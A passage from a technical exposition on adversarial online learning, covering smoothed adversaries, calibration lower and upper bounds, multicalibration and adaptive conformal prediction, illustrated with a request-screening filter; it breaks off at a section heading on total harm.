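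$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}+\frac{\varepsilon T}{\sigma}.$$

With σ = 0.01 and 100,000 evenly spaced thresholds, this bound is about 245 errors over 10,000 requests. Without the smoothness condition, an adversary can force an average of at least 5,000. Making σ ten times smaller and using ten times as many thresholds raises the bound only to 268. An adaptive adversary is harder to handle because its later requests can depend on earlier random draws, so the best rule in hindsight can depend on them too.

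### Which restrictions on the adversary are enough?

Blanchard and Kpotufe allow any set U of permitted distributions, and ask which combinations of U and rule class allow sublinear regret. They use a variant of the mistake tree in which each node holds a pair of rules instead of a request. At each node, some distribution in U must give probability at least ε to the requests on which the two rules disagree. For a class of finite VC dimension, sublinear regret against oblivious adversaries is possible exactly when these trees have a maximum depth for every ε > 0.

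Learning therefore only requires that the adversary be unable to concentrate on regions where rules disagree. Against oblivious adversaries, the smoothness condition only needs to hold on those regions, and μₜ(B) may be as large as any function of μ₀(B) that goes to zero as μ₀(B) does. Adaptive adversaries require a more complicated condition and are strictly harder to learn against for some classes of VC dimension 1.

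For linear classifiers, or halfspaces, the two kinds of adversary are equivalent. Halfspaces can be learned exactly when thresholds along each direction in the feature space can be learned. One algorithm also succeeds for every U that allows learning, without knowing U. Until recently, algorithms for smoothed adversaries needed some knowledge of the permitted distributions, which a designer facing unknown attackers is unlikely to have. These results mainly establish when learning is possible. The general algorithms are not efficient, and their regret may be far from optimal.

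Smoothness is plausible when noise outside the attacker's control, such as sensor errors, affects each input. It is less plausible for text, since a sender who finds a wording that gets through can resend it unchanged.

### Comparing the guarantees

An auditor who wants to know how often a filter will err next month can get a number from a statistical guarantee, but only if next month's requests resemble the training data. A regret bound can't provide that number in advance, because its limit on the filter's errors depends on how well the best rule will do on requests that haven't come yet.

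| Guarantee | Assumption about the data | What it guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors on past data | i.i.d. | Risk close to that of the best rule | Drift and reactions to the filter |
| Online-to-batch | i.i.d., each example used once | Risk close to that of the best rule, for the average or a random hypothesis | The last hypothesis, as well as drift |
| Online-to-PAC | i.i.d. | A small gap between training error and risk, for any training method | Whether the training error is low |
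| Dependent-data bounds | Stationary, with fading dependence | The same kind of gap, with a larger bound | Drift, and a way to check the assumption |
| Regret against a smoothed adversary | Inputs not too concentrated, any labels | Sublinear regret if the VC dimension is finite | Exact repeats and finely aimed inputs |
| Regret on every sequence | None | Sublinear regret if the Littlestone dimension is finite | How well the best rule does |
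| Mistake bound | Some rule in the class is always right | A fixed cap on errors if the Littlestone dimension is finite | When the errors happen |

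## Can probability forecasts be calibrated against an adversary?

So far the filter's output has been yes or no. Suppose it instead reports the probability that each request is unsafe, and staff decide what to do. They will want to know whether about 20% of the requests marked "20%" turn out to be unsafe. If the reported probability roughly matches the unsafe fraction in this way for every probability the filter reports, its forecasts are calibrated.

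To measure how far forecasts are from this ideal, let n(p) be the number of rounds in which the filter reports the probability p, and let m(p) be the number of those requests that turn out to be unsafe. The calibration error is

$$\text{CalErr}_T=\sum_{p}\big|\,m(p)-p\,n(p)\,\big|.$$

Here is the calculation for ten forecasts:

| Forecast | Times used | Unsafe requests expected | Unsafe requests observed | Gap |
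|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 |

The total calibration error is 1.6, or 0.16 per forecast. The two forecasts of 0.5 each missed by 0.5 in opposite directions, so these misses cancel. Misses cancel only within a row of the table. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if the total calibration error grows more slowly than T.

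### Why a deterministic forecaster must fail

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, studied forecasters whose probabilities obey the laws of probability theory and who learn each day's result before making the next forecast. Given the past, such a forecaster expects the outcome minus the forecast to be zero on average. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, the running total of these differences over days with a forecast near 30% is therefore a martingale, as in the previous section, and the average difference on those days tends to zero. The forecaster is thus certain of being calibrated in the long run.

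Dawid found this troubling, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated. Suppose someone forecasts the median temperature for each day, and 80% of the actual temperatures are higher. A forecaster who follows the theory has to attribute this to chance, however long it continues. The conflict would disappear if some method were calibrated on every possible sequence, but Dawid doubted that one existed.

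Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior guarantees calibrated forecasts, by letting the weather depend on the forecast. For example, whenever the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher. Higher forecasts are wrong too, so the frequency of rain never matches the forecast. Dawid gave a simpler example the same year. Applied to the filter, it has the adversary label a request "unsafe" if the forecast is below 0.5 and "safe" otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. The errors for a given forecast value are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and the calibration error after T requests is at least T/2.

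This adversary has to know the forecast in advance, and drawing the forecast at random prevents that, as in the first section. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can bring forecasts and frequencies as close together as desired on every sequence. They first reported the result in 1991, but according to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

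### Hart's proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995. It starts with a much easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy but not the results of the adversary's coin flips. The forecaster can then calculate qₜ, the probability that the next label is "unsafe" given everything so far. It rounds qₜ to the nearest of N evenly spaced values, 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on, and announces the result, pₜ.

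Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), so it adds at most T/(2N) to the calibration error. The rest of the error comes from chance. For each forecast value p, let

$$G(p)=\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(y_t-q_t).$$

Given the past, each term has mean zero, so the product of any two different terms also averages zero. The square of each term averages at most 1/4, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. The expected square of G(p) is therefore at most a quarter of the expected n(p), and the expected size of G(p) is at most half the square root of the expected n(p). The n(p) add up to T, and a sum of N square roots is largest when they are all equal, so chance adds at most ½√(NT) in total. Together,

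$$\mathbb E[\text{CalErr}_T]\;\le\;\frac{T}{2N}+\frac12\sqrt{NT}.$$

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer rounds for each value, so less of the chance error cancels. With N = T^(1/3), each term is ½T^(2/3), and the bound is T^(2/3). For a million requests and 100 possible forecasts, the bound is 10,000, which averages to 1 percentage point per request. Reducing that average to a tenth of a point takes a billion requests.

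The forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy, so Hart uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies to two-player games with finitely many strategies. If a player has a good reply to each randomised strategy of the opponent, the theorem guarantees that the player also has one randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them. Outside such games, having a good reply to each strategy doesn't guarantee that a single reply works against all of them. Here there are N possible forecasts, two labels and T rounds, so the game is finite. Some randomised forecaster therefore keeps its expected calibration error below T^(2/3) against every adversary, including adaptive ones.

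The proof doesn't include a method for making these forecasts. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, explain one way in which randomness helps. Suppose the filter's past forecasts of 0.4 were too high and its past forecasts of 0.5 were too low, each with a gap of at least 1. The filter flips a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.5. If the request is safe, a forecast of 0.4 increases the calibration error by 0.4, while a forecast of 0.5 reduces it by 0.5. If the request is unsafe, 0.4 reduces the error by 0.6 and 0.5 increases it by 0.5. Either way the error falls by 0.05 on average, even though the filter hasn't looked at the request. The name for this technique, forecast hedging, comes from Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022).

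### The search for the true rate

An adversary that flips fair coins forces a calibration error of order √T. Over a million flips, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an expected error of about 400, far below Hart's upper bound of 10,000. For two decades nobody could improve either bound.

Qiao and Valiant point out that one natural way to strengthen the adversary fails to force an error above order √T. The adversary divides the rounds into T^(1/3) blocks and raises the probability of an unsafe label from one block to the next. A forecaster who reports the true probability in each round accumulates chance errors in every block, for a total of order T^(2/3), but one who reports the overall average in every round ends with an error of only order √T.

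The adversary can exploit this by stopping early. Halfway through, most labels have been "safe", so the average is far too high a forecast. If the adversary answers "safe" from then on, those gaps can only grow. In general, an adversary that sees a large calibration error at any point can keep at least half of it by repeating one label until the end.

The forecaster can also cancel chance errors later. Suppose that, by chance, more than half of the requests forecast at 0.5 were unsafe. If the true probability then drops to 0.3, the forecaster can keep forecasting 0.5 until the unsafe share falls back to half. To prevent this, the adversary should next choose probabilities above 0.5.

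Qiao and Valiant turn this contest into a board game called sign preservation. The board is a row of n empty cells, which stand for probabilities from low to high. In each round the adversary picks an empty cell, and the forecaster puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus means a surplus of unsafe labels at that probability, and a minus means a shortage. Each move also deletes every plus to the right of the chosen cell and every minus to its left, because the forecaster could now cancel those errors. The adversary tries to finish with as many signs as possible.

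On seven cells, the adversary can start in the middle, move right after a plus and left after a minus, and halve the remaining range each time. All three signs remain after three rounds. The same attack defeats threshold rules, and it is just as inefficient here, because each extra sign requires twice as many cells. Qiao and Valiant preserve at least 4.5ᵏ signs on 255ᵏ cells by nesting copies of a 255-cell game inside each other, which let them prove that an adversary can force a calibration error of order T^0.528.

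In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) let the adversary reuse cells whose signs are gone. They prove that this version of the game determines whether a forecaster can improve on the exponent 2/3. No forecaster could do so if the adversary could always preserve a fixed fraction of n signs in n rounds on n cells. If the forecaster can keep the number of preserved signs below order n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0, an exponent smaller than 2/3 is possible.

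They show that the forecaster can do this by splitting the board into halves, and each half into halves again. If the adversary keeps moving between the two halves, its moves delete many signs. If it finishes with the left half before moving right, that move deletes every minus on the left. The forecaster can then place more minuses on the right, and so fewer pluses. Either way, the forecaster saves a constant factor each time the board doubles, which lowers the exponent. The calibration error is of order T^(2/3−ε/18), for an unspecified ε. They also raise the lower bound to T^0.54389, even for an oblivious adversary.

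Like Hart's proof, theirs uses the minimax theorem and gives no practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that replaces the unknown probabilities qₜ with estimates and corrects for the resulting errors. It is efficient in the sense that its running time is polynomial, of order T^3.5 log T, which is roughly 10²² steps for a million rounds.

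In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. The improvement matters for the theory but is tiny in practice. Ignoring constants, the new bound is about 5% lower than the old one at a million rounds, and it reaches half the old one only at about 10⁸¹ rounds. As of December 2026, nobody has closed the gap between the exponents 0.54389 and 0.66294.

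### Smooth calibration and distance from calibration

Part of the difficulty is that a small change in the forecasts can cause a large change in the calibration error. In the table above, suppose the filter had reported 0.49 for the unsafe request and 0.51 for the safe one, instead of 0.5 for both. The two misses would no longer cancel, and the calibration error would rise from 1.6 to 2.62.

Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, study a measure without such jumps. The calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight. In the example it is 1.6 both before and after the small change. A related measure, the smooth calibration error, is

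$$\max_{f}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t),$$

where f can be any function with values between −1 and 1 that never changes faster than its input. Nearby forecasts get similar weights, so their misses can cancel.

Qiao and Zheng prove that a forecaster can keep the error to order √T by both measures. Deterministic forecasters can achieve this too. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite one whose calibration distance is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence, or 2,001 for a million requests.

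When the labels are fair coin flips, a forecaster can make the calibration distance grow only like a power of log T, so coin flips don't show that √T is the best possible rate. Qiao and Zheng's forecaster does this by starting with 0.5 and later shifting its forecasts slightly to cancel the accumulated error. The shifts are so small that they add almost nothing to this distance. The best lower bound Qiao and Zheng could prove for adversarial labels was of order T^(1/3).

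Ji and Gu closed this gap in November 2026 with an adversary that makes the shifts add to the forecaster's error. It tracks S, the number of unsafe labels so far minus the sum of the forecasts. When S is positive, the adversary makes the next label more likely to be "unsafe", so the forecaster must go even higher to bring S back towards zero. These high forecasts then exceed the true probabilities, while low forecasts fall short of them when S is negative. Weighting the errors by a function f that decreases steadily with the forecast reveals this pattern. If the forecaster lets S drift to √T/3 in either direction, the adversary repeats one label until the end, and S can't move back towards zero. Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth calibration error of at least (9/155)√T, or 58 for a million rounds. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra developed some of the ideas for the proof.

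### What calibration is worth to someone who acts on the forecasts

Suppose admitting an unsafe request incurs a loss of 1 and blocking a safe one incurs a loss of 0.25. Staff who trust the forecasts should block a request when its forecast is above 0.2. If 30% of the requests marked 0.3 are unsafe, the average loss is 0.175 from blocking them and 0.3 from admitting them. As long as the forecasts are calibrated, no other fixed response to any forecast would have given a lower average loss.

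Swap regret makes this precise. It compares the costs of the actions aₜ with what they would have been under the best rule σ for replacing actions, such as "block whatever you admitted":

$$\text{SwapRegret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)-\min_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\sigma(a_t)).$$

Ordinary regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one, so it is never larger than swap regret.

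Calibration error limits the swap regret of anyone who trusts the forecasts. If exactly p × n(p) of the requests marked p were unsafe, the staff's response to p would be the best one. Each unsafe request more or fewer than that changes the difference in total cost between blocking and admitting by 1.25, the sum of the two costs. The swap regret is therefore at most 1.25 times the calibration error. With Hart's bound for a million requests, this is at most 12,500, or 0.0125 per request. For any costs between 0 and 1, the factor is at most 2, so the same forecasts can serve many users with different costs, and the filter can produce them without using those costs.

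A learner that knows its losses can aim for low swap regret directly. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for learners that choose a number between 0 and 1 and have convex losses that don't change too abruptly. The algorithm's swap regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bound was of order T^(2/3).

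Foster and Vohra (1997) showed that if all players in a repeated game make calibrated forecasts of their opponents' moves and choose the best responses to those forecasts, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain from any rule for replacing one action with another.

Smooth calibration doesn't protect users in the same way, because a small change in a forecast can reverse a decision. Hartline, Wu and Yang point out this mismatch in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, and the filter reports 0.199 for each of those and 0.201 for each safe one. Changing every forecast to 0.2 would make them perfectly calibrated, so the calibration distance is at most 10. But staff who block above 0.2 admit every unsafe request and block every safe one, for a total loss of 4,000, compared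 with 2,000 if they had blocked everything. The ordinary calibration error does reveal the problem, since it is about 3,200. So the measure with the known √T rate suits users who respond gradually to forecasts, but not those who apply a sharp cutoff.

### Calibration without skill or honesty

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. Dawid notes that someone who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. In an example from Dagan and colleagues, it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who says 100% and then 0% is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day. Likewise, a filter that gives every request a 0.03 probability of being unsafe is calibrated if 3% of them are. Staff have no regret from trusting it, but they can't use it to decide which requests to block.

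A forecaster can also lower its calibration error by reporting probabilities that differ from its best estimates. Qiao and Valiant describe a sequence that starts with coin flips and continues with labels the forecaster can predict perfectly. Suppose a filter gives each of the first 100 requests a 0.5 probability of being unsafe, and only 42 are unsafe, so the calibration error is 8. The next 100 requests are all unsafe, and the filter can predict this with certainty. If it marks the first 16 of these 0.5 as well, 58 of the 116 requests marked 0.5 are unsafe, which is exactly half. The calibration error falls to zero, but staff who block only requests marked above 0.6 have admitted 16 requests that the filter could have identified as unsafe.

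*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) warns that measures which reward misreporting encourage biased predictions and erode trust in outside forecasters. The forecaster that Dagan and colleagues use to get calibration error below T^(2/3) deliberately announces a value slightly to one side of the true probability. This makes the direction of the resulting error predictable, so the forecaster can cancel it later.

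Auditors can make this harder by checking calibration on selected rounds as well as on the whole sequence. Dawid's theorem covers any selection that depends only on what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as all rounds that follow an unsafe request. An honest forecaster with accurate probabilities passes every such test in the long run. In the example, an auditor could select only the requests whose features showed they were certainly unsafe, and would find that 16 of them had a forecast of 0.5. Requiring calibration within groups of requests makes this kind of check part of the guarantee.

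## Can the guarantees hold for every group and for prediction intervals?

Suppose the filter gives each of 10,000 requests a 0.15 probability of being unsafe, and 1,500 of them are unsafe. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. But half of the requests are in English, and only 5% of those are unsafe, compared with 25% of the rest. The forecasts are 10 points too high for the English requests and 10 points too low for the others, so the errors cancel in the overall average.

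With the losses from the previous section, staff block only requests marked above 0.2, so they admit everything. Blocking all the non-English requests would have reduced their total loss by about 310. Calibration guarantees only that staff can't do better using the forecast alone, and here the language of a request contains information that the forecast leaves out.

Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a given collection at once. The groups may overlap, so one request can count as English, medical and late-night. For a collection 𝒢, the multicalibration error is the calibration error of the worst group:

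$$\text{MCErr}_T=\max_{G\in\mathcal G}\;\sum_{p}\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p,\;x_t\in G}(y_t-p)\Big|.$$

In the example, the error is 0 for all requests together but 500 for each language group, so the multicalibration error is 500.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, out of concern about discrimination. They describe a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that number is the community's true average, the forecasts are calibrated within the community, yet the lender turns away everyone in it, including the creditworthy members. Calibration protects those members only if the collection of groups includes one that distinguishes them from the rest of the community.

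Multicalibration can't cover every possible group, because that would require perfect predictions. After the fact, an auditor can always find some set of people who repaid more often than forecast, perhaps only by luck. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include the groups that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as all combinations of four attributes. They also show how to make an existing predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

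### An algorithm for many groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues work with data from a fixed distribution. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for the online setting, where an adversary chooses the requests and labels. The learner sees which groups a request belongs to before it makes a forecast.

The algorithm divides the forecasts into n buckets, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each group G and bucket i, it keeps a running total V(G, i) of label minus forecast. A large positive total means that forecasts in that bucket have been too low for that group. The algorithm combines all these totals into one number,

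$$W=\sum_{G,\,i}\left(e^{\eta V(G,i)}+e^{-\eta V(G,i)}\right).$$

W corresponds to the total weight in Hedge, with one "expert" for each combination of group, bucket and direction of error. The largest total dominates the sum, so keeping W small keeps every total small.

When a request x arrives, the algorithm computes for each bucket

$$C_i=\sum_{G\ni x}\left(e^{\eta V(G,i)}-e^{-\eta V(G,i)}\right),$$

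which is positive if forecasts in bucket i have mostly been too low for the groups that contain x. If the request is unsafe with probability q and the forecast is p, the expected increase in W is at most

$$\eta\,(q-p)\,C_i+2\eta^2W.$$

A learner that knew q could forecast p = q and make the first term zero. The minimax theorem implies that some random forecast does essentially as well without knowing q. Hart's proof applied this theorem to the whole T-round game, which gave no usable method. Gupta and colleagues apply it to one round at a time, where the solution is simple enough to write down.

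If every C_i is positive, the algorithm forecasts 1, and if every C_i is negative, it forecasts 0. Otherwise, two neighbouring buckets have C values with opposite signs, or some C_i is exactly zero. Suppose C is 3 for the bucket from 0.2 to 0.3, and −1 for the bucket from 0.3 to 0.4. The algorithm forecasts a number just below 0.3 with probability 1/4, and exactly 0.3 with probability 3/4. The two forecasts are almost equal, but they count towards different buckets. The average of C is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0, so the first term is practically zero whatever label the adversary chooses.

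W therefore grows by a factor of at most about 1 + 2η² per round. It starts at 2n|𝒢|, and the best choice of η keeps the expected size of the largest total below about

$$2\sqrt{2T\ln(2n|\mathcal G|)}.$$

For a million requests, 1,000 groups and ten buckets, the bound is about 8,900. If each group is defined by the values of four out of 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.7 million groups, and the bound rises only to 12,000. The computation grows much faster, because each request belongs to 230,300 of those groups and the algorithm has to go through all of them.

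The guarantee is much weaker for small groups. If 100,000 requests from one group fall into the same bucket, an error of 8,900 means the average forecast is off by about 9 percentage points. If the group has fewer than 8,900 requests in the bucket, the bound allows every forecast for them to be completely wrong.

### Why groups make calibration harder

The bound of 8,900 applies to each bucket separately. The multicalibration error, like the calibration error, adds up the errors for all forecast values in a group. The best algorithms keep it to order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on this exponent.

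In the hard case, the forecaster sees the true probability that each request is unsafe. Suppose a million requests are divided equally among 100 known probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. A forecaster who reports the true probability uses each value 10,000 times. By chance, the number of unsafe requests at each value differs from the expected number by about 38, so the total error is about 3,800. With T requests and T^(1/3) probabilities, the total error grows like T^(2/3).

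As the previous section explained, a forecaster in plain calibration can cancel a surplus of unsafe labels at 0.5 by still forecasting 0.5 when the true probability is lower. Three groups are enough to prevent this if membership can depend on the forecast. The first group contains requests whose forecast is clearly above the true probability, the second contains those whose forecast is clearly below it, and the third contains the rest. The misreported forecasts of 0.5 fall in the first group, where all the errors are in the same direction and add up, so they can't cancel the earlier surplus, which remains in the third group.

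Usually, though, membership depends only on the request. The proof for this case uses about log³ T groups and a sequence that the adversary fixes in advance. The groups come from Walsh functions, which are patterns of plus and minus signs over the list of true probabilities. The distance between a forecast v and a true probability x is v − x multiplied by a sign, which is plus if x is below v and minus otherwise. A weighted sum of the patterns closely reproduces this sign, with weights that add up to order log T. So if the total distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities is large, at least one group must have a large error. If the total distance is small, the forecaster has to use many different values, and chance errors add up at each of them.

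This shows that the error must grow faster for multicalibration than for plain calibration, for which Dai and Fishelson proved an upper bound with the smaller exponent of 0.66294. But for groups that depend only on the request, the lower bound is T^(2/3) divided by log² T, and log² T is about 190 for a million requests. Ignoring constants, this bound exceeds Dai and Fishelson's only beyond about 10^1,960 rounds. The result therefore settles the rate of growth but is of very little use for estimating the error over a realistic number of rounds.

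With a fixed number of such groups, there is no separation. A filter with three groups can run eight plain forecasters, one for each combination of memberships, and pass each request to the matching one. If the plain forecaster's error is at most T^(2/3), the multicalibration error is at most 8 × (T/8)^(2/3), which is twice the plain bound. Ten groups need 1,024 forecasters and multiply the bound by about ten. This doesn't work if membership depends on the forecast, because the filter would need the forecast before it could choose which forecaster to use. The best rate is still unknown when the number of groups grows with T but more slowly than log³ T.

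### Smaller errors on easy sequences

A forecaster with a fixed grid of 100 values may accumulate chance errors at many of them, even if the true probability never changes. The algorithm in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by refining its grid only where it makes forecasts. It starts with a single interval from 0 to 1 and forecasts the midpoint. It splits an interval of width w in half after using it about L/w² times, where L is the logarithm of eT times the number of groups.

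At that point the two sources of error are equal. Rounding adds an error of at most w per use, while chance errors grow only with the square root of the number of uses. For a million requests, with the whole population as the only group, the first interval splits after about 15 uses, intervals of width 1/2 after about 60, and intervals of width 1/4 after about 240.

If the true probability stays near 0.3, forecasts far from 0.3 quickly build up a consistent error, so the algorithm stops using them and never splits those intervals. The table shows how the error grows. Its figures are for a million requests and omit constants and logarithms.

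| Sequence | Growth of the error | A million requests |
|---|---|---|
| One constant probability, no groups | √T | 1,000 |
| Ten stretches, each with a constant probability, no groups | √(10T) | 3,200 |
| Four risk levels, with groups that mark them | √(12T) | 3,500 |
| Worst case | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

In the third row, each request has a visible risk level, such as routine, elevated, high or critical, and its true probability depends only on that level. The probability can change with every request, as long as the collection includes groups such as "at least elevated" and "at least high". The algorithm doesn't need to be told which row applies. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) studies the same question for labels with more than two values, but its bound has a constant of at least a million.

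### Prediction intervals that adapt

Suppose the service predicts how many minutes a reviewer will need for each request, and gives an interval that should contain the true time in 90% of cases. Conformal prediction can build such intervals around the output of any model. With 999 past errors, it finds the 900th smallest and extends the interval that far on each side of the prediction. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the interval contains the true time with probability 90%.

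If reviews start taking longer, past errors are too small a guide and the intervals miss too often. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by adjusting a single number. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the rate the method aims for in round t, so the interval includes errors up to the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past ones. Let errₜ be 1 if the interval misses and 0 otherwise. The update is

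$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

With a target of 10% and a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.001. The method gives the set of all possible values if αₜ falls below 0, and the empty set if αₜ rises above 1.

The proof that the long-run miss rate meets the target takes only a few lines. Below 0, the full set can't miss, so αₜ must rise. Above 1, the empty set always misses, so αₜ must fall. No step is larger than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates from round 1 to round T, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving

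$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

The left side can't be large, so the sum on the right can't be either. Dividing by γT gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.91/100, so the miss rate is within 0.91 percentage points of the target. The proof requires no assumptions about the data or the quality of the model.

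The method also needs no randomness, although a deterministic probability forecaster can't be calibrated against an adversary. A learner that predicts sets can always choose a set that is certain to contain the outcome or one that is certain not to, while a probability forecaster has no equivalent of either option.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005. Over windows of 500 trading days, the miss rate stayed within the range they would expect if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. A version that kept αₜ fixed did much worse on some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The theorem alone doesn't explain this success, because with that step size it only guarantees that the miss rate in a 500-day window is within about 40 percentage points of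 the target.

### Meeting the target with useless intervals

A learner can meet a 10% target for its miss rate without looking at the data. It predicts the set of all possible outcomes nine times, then the empty set once, and repeats this cycle. Exactly 10% of the sets miss the outcome, but none of them gives any information about it. Gupta and colleagues use a random version of this strategy to show how little a guarantee about average coverage requires.

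The adaptive method can end up doing nearly the same thing. Suppose review times grow so fast that every error is larger than all the previous ones, so any interval based on past errors misses. With the settings above, the method misses 12 times in a row, until αₜ is below 0 and it gives the full set. Each full set raises αₜ by 0.001. Once αₜ is back at 0, the method gives a real interval, which misses, and it takes nine more full sets for αₜ to return to 0. This cycle repeats, so the method gives nine full sets for every useless interval, and the theorem still holds.

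The misses can also come in a long run. After 900 easy requests in a row, αₜ has risen from 0.1 to 1 and the intervals have become very narrow, so an adversary can then cause more than 100 consecutive misses. The misses can also all affect the same people. Gupta and colleagues point out that intervals with 95% coverage overall may miss every time for a group that makes up less than 5% of the population.

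### Coverage for groups, short stretches and other losses

Gupta and colleagues extend their multicalibration algorithm to intervals. They require about 90% coverage within each group and among the rounds in which the learner gave roughly the same interval. This rules out the strategy of full and empty sets, since full sets have 100% coverage and empty sets have none. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies the same requirement to conformal prediction, where the learner chooses a threshold for the error in each round. Over n rounds with the same group and threshold, no algorithm can guarantee coverage closer to the target than order 1/√n, because the number of misses varies by chance even with perfect intervals. With a 10% miss rate, the typical deviation is 3 percentage points over 100 rounds and 0.3 percentage points over 10,000.

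As with multicalibration, it matters whether a group depends on the prediction. The group coverage results in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) hold only for groups that don't depend on it.

To prevent long runs of misses, a guarantee must also hold over short stretches, as interval regret bounds do. Gibbs and Candès gave such a result in 2021, but it required knowing how fast the data change, never refitting the model, and assuming that the data come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state switches at random. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes all three conditions, but its bound leads to one on coverage only if the miss probability changes smoothly with αₜ.

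Better use of old data can also improve the intervals. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past errors so that the intervals adapt sooner. The long-run guarantee still holds because its proof depends only on how αₜ changes after hits and misses.

The same proof also works for losses other than misses. Suppose the filter admits requests with a risk score up to some threshold, and a threshold below 0 blocks everything. The loss in each round is 0 if the filter blocks the request, and otherwise the harm the request causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter updates its threshold in the same way as αₜ, with the loss in place of errₜ. With a starting threshold of 0.5, a target of 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, the total harm over 10,000 requests is at most 151, compared with a target total of 100. The filter needs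 feedback only on the requests it admits. But the guarantee requires that the filter can block everything and that doing so counts as harmless, and it doesn't limit how many safe requests the filter blocks.

### The cost of meeting the target too closely

An ideal forecaster, whose intervals each have exactly a 10% chance of missing, would miss about 100,000 times in a million rounds, give or take 300. The adaptive method with a step size of 0.01 always stays within 91 misses of the target. It does this by making intervals too wide after a run of misses and too narrow after a run of hits, even when nothing about the data has changed.

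On i.i.d. data, this makes the intervals worse. If the quantiles are accurate, the true probability of a miss keeps fluctuating around 10% with a standard deviation of about 2 points, however long the method runs. With ordinary conformal prediction, the deviation averages at most about 0.1 points over a million rounds.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much of this extra error is unavoidable. They require the miss rate to stay within order T^(−β) of the target on every sequence, so a larger β means a stricter guarantee. They measure the error by adding up how far the miss probability is from the target in each round on i.i.d. data. If β is at most 1/2, the smallest total is of order √T, the same as for ordinary conformal prediction. If β is larger, the total is at least of order T^β, because the learner has to correct deviations that an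 ideal forecaster would leave alone. The adaptive method with a fixed step size has β = 1, so its total grows in proportion to T.

Their own algorithm keeps the total at the smallest possible order for every β. It uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range. Shrinking the adaptive method's steps over time also helps, but less. At β = 1/2, it gives a total of order T^(3/4) instead of √T, or about 32,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

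## Which safety requirements can a regret bound express?

The guarantees so far limit totals and averages, such as the number of errors or the share of intervals that miss, so they can express a safety requirement only if it also concerns a total or an average. They can't express a requirement about when mistakes happen. They also can't express a requirement to survive every round, because the chance of survival is a product over rounds rather than a sum.

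### Total harm

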